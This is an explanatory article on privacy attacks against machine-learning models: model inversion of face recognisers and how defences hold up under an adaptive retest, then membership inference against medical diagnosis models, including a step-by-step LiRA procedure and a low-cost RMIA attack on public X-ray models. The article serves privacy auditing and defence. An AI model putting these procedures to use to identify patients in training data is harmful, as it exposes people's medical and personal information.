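Researchers train a separate network, the evaluator, on the same private photographs. The attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator assigns to the intended person. Against a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, Plug & Play reached 88%, while the best earlier attack reached 62%. Producing 200 reconstructions took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Attacks on several larger networks reached 93% to 95%, and in one of those cases, leaving out the final selection lowered accuracy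 by more than 13 points. With a generator trained on faces in works of art, accuracy was still 73% to 80% on FaceScrub but only 31% to 40% on CelebA, another celebrity collection, from which researchers normally use the 1,000 people with the most photographs.

The attacker gets a likeness of a class rather than a copy of a training photograph. The generator adds clothing and backgrounds that the tightly cropped training photographs didn't contain. The target model also holds only the features it needed to tell this person from the others, so if only one man in its classes has a beard, it may reveal the beard and little else. This is still serious for a privacy assessment, because people can recognise someone from a likeness.

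### How the defences are meant to work

Some defences are designed to limit how much information about the photographs gets into the model. MID adds a training penalty that grows with the mutual information between the photographs and the network's internal representations, meaning how much one reveals about the other. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between a photograph and the network's intermediate layers, and rewards dependence between those layers and the correct label. TL-DMI starts from a network already trained on public images and freezes its early layers, so only the later layers learn from the private photographs.

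All three reduce attack accuracy, but perhaps not for the reason their designers gave. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) measured dependence in defended and undefended networks with BiDO's own metric, and found slightly more in BiDO's networks than in undefended ones. When they increased BiDO's penalty until dependence in the early layers collapsed, attack accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

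They also deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every FaceScrub photograph before training. The attack still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended network of about the same accuracy trained on whole photographs. They used a statistical method for selecting useful inputs to choose which pixels to keep, so the remaining 2.2% may have held much of what distinguishes the faces. Even so, the experiment shows that a model trained on a small part of each photograph can still be vulnerable when the generator can fill in the rest.

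In another experiment, they shuffled the labels. The network memorised its training set almost perfectly, but the attack recovered nothing useful. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each class after shuffling is a random mixture of people and has no single face for the attack to reconstruct.

Other defences leave the information in the model and try to stall the search. Negative label smoothing (NegLS), from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, changes the labels used in training. Normally the target for a photograph is 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. Smoothing mixes this with an even spread over all C people:

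$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With three people and α = 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Developers often smooth labels this way because it tends to improve accuracy. With α = −0.3, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalizes any probability assigned to the wrong people and makes the network extremely confident on almost every input.

A small experiment with points on a plane shows why negative label smoothing hinders inversion. Struppek and colleagues trained networks to sort the points into three classes, then moved a point from one class until the network was more than 95% confident that it belonged to another. With ordinary smoothing, the point travelled a long way and stopped 0.65 units from the nearest real example, compared with 3.23 units for unsmoothed labels. With negative smoothing, it stopped after only 53 steps, far from any real data,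 because confidence rose sharply as soon as it crossed the border between the classes. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing cut the accuracy of the Plug & Play attack from 94.3% to 14.3%, but also lowered the recogniser's own accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%. Ordinary smoothing increased leakage, raising attack accuracy on CelebA from 82% to 93%.

*Trap-MID* (Liu and Chen, 2024) defends a face recogniser with decoys. It gives each person in the training data their own faint pattern, and trains the network to assign any face to person c if c's pattern is blended in. The pattern can make up less than 1% of the image. An attacker searching for a face that the model assigns to c should then find an arbitrary face with the pattern before reaching c's real features. Earlier decoy defences trained the recogniser to accept strangers' faces as the protected person, which is a security risk if it is used to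 unlock doors. Liu and Chen prove that a decoy becomes more attractive to the attack as the network reacts more strongly to the pattern and as the altered images look more natural, but they say this does not guarantee that the attack will settle on the decoy.

### The October 2026 retest

The NegLS and Trap-MID teams had both tried some adaptive attacks on their own defences. The NegLS team had tested a different loss and a higher learning rate, but only separately. Smith, Torp and Breuer combined the two changes in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026).

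They kept the target models and the generator fixed and changed two settings of the Plug & Play attack. They raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.005 to 0.05 so the search could escape dead ends where smaller steps would leave it stuck. They also replaced the Poincaré loss, using the usual classifier loss in one version and NegLS's own trick of setting the target above 1 in another. If the attacker aims for 1.05, the derivative becomes the confidence minus 1.05, which is still −0.05 when the model is completely certain, so the search always has a slope to follow.

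The tests covered thirteen kinds of model: one with no defence, eight with published defences, two with adversarial training at different strengths, one with MixUp, and a deliberately fragile model called AT-AT. MixUp is a common training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Of the defences not yet described, RoLSS removes a late shortcut connection that helps gradients flow through the network, RoLSS-SSF only weakens that connection, and MIDRE trains on photographs with random patches erased. Smith and colleagues trained each kind on FaceScrub and on CelebA, using two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. With three versions of the attack, that made 156 combinations.

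These are the attack accuracies for ResNet-152. "Strongest" means the best result from the standard attack and the two altered ones.

| Model | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
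| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% | 41.5% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

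Leakage rose in 25 of the 26 pairs. On FaceScrub, Trap-MID leaked more under the altered attack than an undefended model had under the standard one. NegLS went from one of the best defences to a middling one, and did even worse on DenseNet-169, where attack accuracy rose from 20.8% to 83.9%. This closely resembles how earlier defences against adversarial examples failed. Their obfuscated gradients stopped an attack without removing the weakness.

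Some of the defences still helped. The undefended model also leaked more, and TL-DMI's 45.9% is a real reduction from that model's 96.9%. NegLS's figure barely changed on CelebA. The very low CelebA figures for the two RoLSS models are weaker evidence of protection than they seem, because those models correctly identified only 54% and 43% of people in normal use.

The retest also has limits as an attack, because Smith and colleagues applied the same two changes to every model and did not tailor the attack to each defence, for example by finding and filtering out Trap-MID's patterns. The strongest figures are therefore lower limits on what each model leaks. When they made the same changes to IF-GMI, a newer attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers, leakage rose only for NegLS (from 8.7% to 53.2%) and the two RoLSS models. The changes weakened the attack on most of the others,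 so no single setting suits every attack.

### A second opinion on the same faces

Attack accuracy depends on the evaluator as well as the attack. Smith and colleagues used adversarial training to build a second evaluator and tested it on the same saved images. For the more strongly adversarially trained FaceScrub model, the ordinary evaluator recognised the intended person in 43.0% of the reconstructions and the second evaluator in 90.1%. For the undefended model, the ordinary evaluator had the higher rate, 82.3% compared with 46.3%.

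Their explanation is that networks recognise faces from two kinds of clue. Robust features, such as the shape of a nose, survive small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are patterns too faint to see that help identify people in new photographs, but a tiny change can reverse them. An ordinary network uses both kinds, while an adversarially trained one relies more on robust features.

When the target model is adversarially trained, the attack recovers mostly visible structure. These reconstructions mostly lack the faint patterns that an ordinary evaluator relies on, so it marks many good likenesses as failures. A reconstruction from an ordinary network may contain those patterns without looking much like the person, and an ordinary evaluator then counts it as a success when a human would not.

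Neither evaluator is a definitive measure of likeness. A third estimate comes from FaceNet, a network that places similar faces close together, by taking the distance between a reconstruction and the nearest real photograph. Under the strongest attacks on FaceScrub, the undefended model's reconstructions were closest, at 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the two adversarially trained models. By that measure, the adversarially trained models leak less. But FaceNet also relies on some features more than others, and a direct check would be to have people try to pick the person out of a line-up, as Fredrikson and colleagues did in 2015.

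### Does privacy cost robustness?

If robust features are the visible ones, a model that relies on them should be easier to invert, and a model that avoids them should be more private and easier to fool. Torp and colleagues found this pattern among undefended models and those defended with MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. They fitted a formula that predicts leakage from accuracy on normal photographs and accuracy under AutoAttack:

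$$\text{logit}(\text{leakage}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{clean}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

The subscripts give the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The logit converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. On 18 models, the formula had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Even a change of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level out of 255. Torp and colleagues had to use changes this small because every model in their comparison scored about zero at the usual limit of 8/255. The defences therefore give up robustness that an operator could not have relied on against a real attacker. The trade-off matters more to someone who wants to use adversarial training and also keep faces private.

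To test for cause and effect, Torp and colleagues built AT-AT, short for anti-adversarial training. It computes the tiny change to a photograph that makes the model favour some other, randomly chosen person, then trains the model to give the changed photograph that other person's label. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original label. AT-AT therefore rewards the model for using patterns nobody can see, while a second term in the loss keeps it accurate on normal photographs. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and gave half of them, chosen at random, the AT-AT term. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. However, AT-AT makes models extremely fragile. In the retest, the AT-AT model for FaceScrub correctly classified 94.1% of normal photographs but only 11.9% after changes of 0.00001.

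Torp and colleagues had found that their formula did not hold for defences that interfere with the attack's gradients, such as NegLS and Trap-MID. Smith and colleagues suspected that those defences only looked like exceptions because the attacks on them had failed. They refitted the formula on 16 models (undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI) and used it to predict the leakage of 32 others:

| Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the 32 models | Typical error |
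|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Strongest | Ordinary | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Strongest | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 16 points |

Robustness and leakage might go together for a geometric reason. The faces a generator can produce form a curved surface in the space of all possible images, and an attacker who adjusts the latent vector can move only along that surface. The attacker can't use any part of the target's gradient that points off the surface, towards images that aren't faces. Adversarially trained models have gradients that visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, so more of the gradient is usable. An alignment score measures this as the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the surface. On FaceScrub, the score was 0.42 for the weaker adversarially trained model, 0.14 for the undefended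 one and 0.02 for AT-AT.

However, the alignment score was a poor predictor, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085 on the 32 models. The NegLS model had a higher score than the undefended model, even though the standard attack recovered almost nothing from the NegLS model. Smith and colleagues point out that the score, unlike robustness, depends on the path one particular attack takes.

Mejia and colleagues, whom Smith and colleagues cite, had reported in 2019 that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to inversion. Song, Shokri and Mittal found in the same year that it can also increase membership leakage. The two effects may have different causes. Inversion benefits from visible features shared by all of a person's photographs, while membership inference depends on how differently the model behaves on training photographs and new ones. Adversarial training can widen that difference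 by fitting the model to a whole neighbourhood around each training photograph.

A pseudo-R² of 0.740 on models left out of the fitting is fairly good evidence of a pattern, but it is far from establishing a general law. The eight adversarially trained models have accuracies between 63% and 89% under changes of 0.0025, while none of the other 24 reaches 18%. A gap that wide can account for much of the good fit even if the formula ranks those 24 poorly. The 32 models are also not independent, since they come from eight training methods applied to two collections of celebrity faces and two architectures, and the results all use variants of a single attack.

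Trap-MID and TL-DMI have nearly identical robustness on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, and the refitted formula predicts leakage of about 49% for Trap-MID and 46% for TL-DMI. But under the strongest attacks, the adversarially trained evaluator recognised 65.5% of the reconstructions from Trap-MID and 33.8% of those from TL-DMI, so something other than robustness must account for the difference.

The formula also changed between the two papers. In the original, accuracy under the smallest changes had a strong positive coefficient (4.4), and the coefficient for accuracy on normal photographs was close to zero. In the refitted version, the coefficient for the smallest changes is negative (−1.2) and the one for normal accuracy is strongly positive (3.1). The refitted version predicts leakage of about 71% for the FaceScrub AT-AT model, but the measured figure is 4%. Smith and colleagues left AT-AT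 out of this analysis because its designers built it to manipulate robustness, and a new fit on all 52 models, including AT-AT, gave a pseudo-R² of 0.773. But if the formula expresses a general law, it should work for AT-AT, which provides the main evidence of cause and effect.

The AT-AT experiment is better evidence than the correlation, because Torp and colleagues assigned the treatment at random. It shows that this kind of training sharply reduces what these attacks recover. The faces may still be in the model, though, because AT-AT has been tested only against general-purpose attacks. Trap-MID had an even lower alignment score than AT-AT under the standard attack, yet a new loss and a larger step size more than doubled its leakage.

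## Medical diagnosis models: identifying patients in the training data

In a diagnosis model, a class such as "pneumonia" covers thousands of patients, so model inversion reveals little about any one of them. Membership inference, in which the attacker already has a copy of the patient's scan, is the bigger risk.

In an article by Ruth Ntumba for Imperial College London, the computer scientist Ben Glocker says that learning a patient was in the training data may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad sample of the population, but may reveal far more if everyone in the data had the same disease.

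### Shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, set out to measure only the risk people take on by contributing their data. The warfarin attack did not isolate this risk.

The attacker doesn't know which records the target model was trained on, so they can't directly compare its outputs on those records with its outputs on others. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training "shadow models" (most later papers call them reference models), which imitate the target but are trained on data the attacker controls. The attacker runs each shadow model on records it was trained on and records it wasn't, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Each class has its own classifier because a model's typical confidence varies between classes. The attacker then gives the target's output on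 the patient's record to the classifier for the record's class, to predict whether the record was in the training data.

The shadow models need training data that resembles the target model's. An attacker who has no such data can generate it by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes it repeatedly, and keeps the changes that don't lower the target's confidence in a chosen class. This works because records that the target classifies with high confidence tend to resemble its training data.

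Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, without knowing which algorithms the services used. Its median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. With shadow models trained only on synthetic data, it was still 90% accurate against Google's. On records of hospital stays in Texas, its accuracy was more than 70%.

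These figures are averages, and the attack is much weaker when few false positives are allowed. When Carlini and colleagues ran it on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was right 59.6% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found only 0.3% of members. The attack applies the same rule to every record in a class, even though records in the same class can behave differently. A typical chest X-ray gets a confident, correct answer whether or not the model trained on it, while an unusual one may get a confident answer only if the model trained on it.

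### LiRA, step by step

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each record against a standard specific to that record. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray could use LiRA to infer whether a hospital's model trained on it.

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a similar collection of X-rays, so that half the models train on this X-ray and half do not. Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256. The same models can serve for every X-ray in the collection, because each X-ray falls into about half of the training sets.
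2. The attacker runs every reference model on the X-ray and takes its confidence p in the correct diagnosis. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each one to a logit, φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The logits roughly follow a bell curve, which neither the confidences nor the losses do.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the logits from the models that trained on the X-ray and another to the logits from the models that did not. This takes only two means and two variances, so the attack needs far fewer reference models than one that estimates the full shape of each distribution.
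4. The attacker queries the hospital's model once, converts its confidence to a logit φ, and computes how much more likely that logit is under the first curve than under the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker flags the patient as a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on φ identifies more members at the same false-positive rate if the two curves are right.

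Here are two patients for whom the hospital's model is equally confident. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit of models trained with the X-ray | 4.0 (98% confidence) | 2.1 (89%) |
| Mean logit of models trained without it | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| Logit of the hospital's model | 3.48 (97%) | 3.48 (97%) |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 19 | 1.2 |

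The simple loss attack would give both patients the same score. LiRA gives strong evidence that the model trained on Patient A's X-ray but almost no evidence that it trained on Patient B's, because the model gives much the same answer for Patient B whether or not the X-ray was in its training data.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.3% and 1.6% for the older shadow-model attack. LiRA's offline version uses only reference models that did not train on the patient's record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a victim. It estimates how often a model that never trained on the record would be as confident as the target model, which is about 0.7% of the time for Patient A and about 7% for Patient B. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack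 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### RMIA: making do with one reference model

Few attackers can train hundreds of models, and a single model doesn't give them enough outputs to fit a bell curve. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which replaces most of the reference models with comparisons between people's data.

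For the patient's record x, the attacker divides the target's confidence by the average confidence of whatever reference models are available. The attacker does the same for many other records z from the general population, and then computes the share of them that the patient's record beats:

$$\text{score}(x)=\Pr_{z}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)\,/\,p_{\text{ref}}(z)}\ge\gamma\right]$$

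The attacker sets γ to 1 or slightly more. If the target's confidence is 97% and the reference average is 73%, the patient's ratio is 1.33. Suppose 990 of 1,000 comparison records have a lower ratio. With γ = 1, the patient's score is 0.99, and flagging every patient who scores 0.99 or higher should produce a false-positive rate of about 1%. In the offline version, none of the reference models were trained on the patient's record, so their average confidence is too low and the attacker scales it up.

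With one or two reference models, RMIA identified two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA outperforms LiRA however much computing power the attacker has. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) disputes this for attackers with more than 128 reference models. It cites a comparison in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a medical audit, the important change is that an attack no longer needs a lot of computing power.

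### A score for each patient

Researchers had developed these attacks mostly on small photographs and shopping records, and usually reported one number for a whole dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in June, measured the risk to each patient in seven clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Type of record | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
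|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown | Malignant, benign or neither |
| FairVision | Retina images | 28,542 | 28,542 | Type and stage of eye disease |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 | Breast density |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
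| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency visits | 418,007 | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

For each dataset they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, keeping all of a patient's records together. In early experiments they had split the data by record instead, which understated the risk. A model trained without a particular scan had often trained on a similar scan of the same patient, so leaving out the one scan made little difference.

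Every record then has 100 models that trained on it and 100 that did not. As in LiRA, Knolle and colleagues converted the confidences to logits and assumed that each group follows a bell curve. They could then compute an AUC for each record directly:

$$\text{AUC}(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, as it did in randomised smoothing. This AUC is the chance that a random model trained on the record is more confident about it than a random model trained without it. It compares models on a fixed record, whereas an ordinary AUC compares different people under one model. The formula works because the difference between two independent values drawn from bell curves also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference of the two means, its variance is the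 sum of the two variances, and Φ gives the chance that it is above zero.

For Patient A, with logit means of 4 and 1 and variances of 1, the difference is 3 and the square root of the summed variances is 1.41, which gives Φ(3/1.41) = Φ(2.12), or about 0.98. For Patient B, with means of 2.1 and 2.0 and the same variances, the result is Φ(0.1/1.41) = Φ(0.07), or about 0.53. An attacker who knows where to set the threshold can nearly always tell whether a model was trained on Patient A's data, but can do little better than chance for Patient B.

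A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying any one of the records as a member identifies the patient.

### Near-certain cases behind near-chance averages

Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly exposed patients in every dataset, some with scores close to 1. The models still looked safe by the usual measure, one AUC for each dataset, with LiRA doing little better than guessing. The researchers note that even the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate does not adequately show how exposed these patients are.

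The models were reasonably well trained. Knolle and colleagues used standard measures against overfitting, such as randomly shifting images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the version of each model that did best on new patients. Diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results, even though each model was trained on only half the data.

Larger models exposed many more people. On the skin photographs, this is the share of images with a score of 0.95 or higher:

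| Network | Image size | Share scoring 0.95 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2 (about 1.5 million weights) | 64 × 64 pixels | None |
| WRN-40-4 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

In a collection of about 16,500 photographs, this is a rise from none to one or two, then about 16, and finally about 1,600. The larger networks were also considerably better at diagnosis, which fits Feldman's argument that a model must memorise rare cases to be accurate on them.

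The last and largest jump came from giving the same kind of network more detailed images, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Knolle and colleagues trained all these networks with settings chosen for the smallest one, because they lacked the computing power to tune each separately. A developer who tuned a large network carefully might see less leakage. On the much larger CheXpert dataset, the trend was similar but the risk was lower. The largest networks there also diagnosed worse than the smaller ones, so a hospital would have had no reason to accept their extra risk.

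An attacker may not have a patient's full record. For emergency visits, Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of 64 features, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For electrocardiograms, they kept only one of the twelve leads. The attacks generally got weaker, but some patients still had high scores.

### Who the exposed patients are

laSexta's *La IA médica puede exponer la privacidad de pacientes con enfermedades raras* carries an interview in which Moritz Knolle says that the team first looked for features shared by the highest-risk patients and found no clear pattern. The pattern appeared when they compared subgroups. They took the 1% of records with the highest scores in each dataset and checked how often each group appeared there, compared with its share of the whole dataset.

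Among emergency visits, records of Black patients appeared in the top 1% about 31% more often than expected, records of patients with cancer 18% more often, and records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 126% more often. Among mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared about 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts more than 8 times as often. The mammogram models predicted only breast density, and their training labels did not indicate which images contained a suspected tumour.

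Across all comparisons, strong over-representation occurred mostly in groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. The correlation with group size was only weak to moderate, so small group size explains at most part of the over-representation. Some group differences also overlap. For example, Knolle and colleagues warn that the racial differences in the mammogram data probably reflect differences in breast density.

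The statistical tests assume that records are independent, but women in EMBED have about 18 mammograms each on average, so a few highly exposed women could account for many of the records in the top 1%. The results for that dataset are therefore probably less significant than reported, though a thirteenfold excess is unlikely to be due to chance. The top 1% is also defined by rank, so in a dataset with little leakage, many of these records may have modest scores.

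### An attack on two public X-ray models

Knolle and colleagues also simulated an attack by an outsider with few resources. They attacked two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. Their only reference model was a third from the same library, trained on PadChest. They trained no models themselves, and the attack could have run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

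RMIA was tested on 25,000 X-rays from each of the two hospitals. For the Stanford model, the Stanford X-rays counted as members and the Boston ones as non-members, and for the Boston model the roles were reversed. The attack used 500 other X-rays from the same batch as comparison records. It reused the target model's outputs on them, so it sent no extra queries that might look suspicious. The AUC was 0.61 against the Stanford model and 0.65 against the Boston one.

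This test is an unfair version of the membership game because members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model may be more confident on all X-rays from its own hospital, including those of patients it never trained on. Reversing the hospitals' roles rules out the explanation that one hospital's X-rays are easier for any model, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised individual patients or only learned what images from a hospital's scanners look like. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are not comparable with their other results, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mismatch. The test shows that the attack takes few resources to run, but it is weak evidence of how many individuals the attack would correctly identify.

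Federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without pooling their data, does not protect against such an attack, because the attacker uses only the finished model.

### Protecting records and protecting patients

Knolle and colleagues retrained models with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise during training. Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection, and patients' scores fell as ε decreased. Each guarantee also implies an upper limit on the AUC, and in most cases every patient's score was below it. But at the strongest setting, ε = 1, some patients' scores were above the limit.

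This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, because the privacy unit was one record. If δ is small enough to ignore, a guarantee with ε = 1 limits an attack's true-positive rate for a record to at most e (about 2.7) times its false-positive rate. For a patient with five records, the audit compares models trained on all five with models trained on none, so the limit rises to e⁵ (about 148) times. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the guarantee limits the true-positive rate to 0.27% for a single record but only to about 15% for this patient. For a woman with 18 mammograms, the limit is too loose to be useful.

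Some of the excess could also be measurement error. With 100 models in each group, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so among thousands of patients, a few will have measured scores well above their true values by chance. Knolle and colleagues consider the violations expected and recommend using the patient as the privacy unit.

The researchers are optimistic that privacy protection need not reduce accuracy much, and cite other work in which models with strong guarantees lost little accuracy. Their own experiments are weak evidence on this point, because they tuned the private models only at a weak privacy setting, ε = 100. In a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2026), the researchers also call for strict control of access to medical models, and for developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model.

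### Could an attacker do what the auditors did?

A real attacker has one released model, not 200 versions of it, each trained on a known half of the hospital's patients. Knolle and colleagues respond that RMIA needs only one or two reference models. This only partly answers the objection, because their demonstration with one borrowed model reports average success and does not show that the attack can identify the near-certain cases.

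A score of 0.98 means that the two bell curves are far apart, but the attacker must know roughly where they are to exploit this. The best dividing line for Patient A is a logit of 2.5, but for a patient whose curves are centred on 7 and 4 it would be 5.5. Without good reference models, the attacker can't tell which line to use for which patient. The scores are therefore best read as the risk from a well-informed attacker who sees only the model's confidence. This is a reasonable standard for an audit, and such an attacker is plausible. The whole study would take around 900 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so finding similar patient data would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

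Taking the highest of a patient's scores can also overstate their exposure, because every score contains some error and the highest score is likely to be one with an upward error. If 18 mammograms all had a true AUC of 0.5 and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.57. This could make a safe patient look slightly exposed, but could not produce a score of 0.95. Knolle and colleagues also found highly exposed patients in FairVision, where each patient has only one image, so taking the maximum changes nothing. They also published the scores for single records and the patient averages.

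The maximum does not account for a practical difficulty. An attacker who tests all 18 mammograms at a false-positive rate of 1% each could wrongly flag a patient outside the training data up to 18% of the time. To avoid this, the attacker must know in advance which image is most exposed, which again requires good reference models.

### Has LiRA been overstated?

Jebreel and Sánchez published their reassessment three months before the *Nature* study. They argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's effectiveness because they attacked overconfident models, set the threshold using the target's membership labels, and assumed that half of the candidates were members. They repeated the attack with 256 reference models, but set the threshold using those models, as a real attacker would have to. They also considered candidate pools in which only 1% or 10% were members.

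For CIFAR-10, with the attack aiming at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, they found:

| Target model | Accuracy on new images | Members flagged | Precision with 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 93.6% | 4.0% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 0.2% | 67% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained network | 97.0% | 0.08% | 49% |

The original model's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on its training images, although it classified 93.6% of new images correctly. Stronger measures against overfitting cut that ratio to below 2 without reducing accuracy. These measures also made thresholds harder to transfer. In the second row, the attack's actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, more than thirty times the intended rate, and varied widely between target models. Across 41 set-ups, the loss ratio tracked LiRA's success closely, so Jebreel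 and Sánchez suggest using the ratio as a warning sign that takes little computation and requires no attack. They conclude that the models most vulnerable to LiRA are those least suitable for sensitive uses.

The *Nature* study's averages agree with this paper, though the study does not respond to it. Knolle and colleagues also trained their models carefully and found that LiRA did little better than guessing overall. The reassessment's rates are averages over all members, so they can't rule out a small group of patients at high risk. The reassessment also used no medical data. Jebreel and Sánchez warn that scarce data, imbalanced classes and shifts between populations can bring the leakage back, and medical datasets often have all three.

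The two studies had different results with pre-training, so a developer can't assume that it is enough protection. Jebreel and Sánchez found that starting from a network trained on public photographs reduced leakage further. But the skin model that exposed one image in ten had also started from such a network, pre-trained on more than 14 million photographs. The results may differ because Jebreel and Sánchez trained their model for only a few further passes through the data, with strong measures against overfitting.

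The point about base rates does apply to individual patients, even to Patient A, whose score is 0.98. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker has to set the threshold at a logit of about 4.1, and only 46% of the models trained on Patient A's X-ray reach it. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, a flagged candidate is then a member about 82% of the time, which is strong evidence but not proof.

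Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the LiRA procedure twelve times with different random seeds. Only 7.6% of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all twelve. The rankings were more stable. Two runs shared on average 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images, and most of the rest fell just below the cut-off in the other run. This is reassuring for the subgroup results in the *Nature* study, which describe the top 1% as a group, but a single audit is less reliable for giving a hospital a definitive list of exposed patients. Jebreel and Sánchez stress that the instability comes from retraining and does not mean that a particular released model is safe.

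### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody is attacking the model. Three months after the *Nature* study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reported that training a model on a patient's old records can change the model's diagnosis when that patient returns.

Researchers used four datasets: two of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency visits. They split each patient's records by date and trained 200 models, each on the older records of a random half of the patients. No model trained on the later records. For each later record, they tested whether the 100 models trained on that patient's older records gave different predictions from the 100 that were not. As a check, they repeated the test with the models divided at random, and no record showed a significant difference.

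With the real division, 2.25% of 65,402 later emergency-visit records were affected when the model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The figure was 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for logistic regression, so the problem is not limited to deep learning. Most changes in predicted probability were small, but a few across the four datasets exceeded 70 percentage points. The effect generally faded with time, though in the largest electrocardiogram dataset it still appeared in some records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

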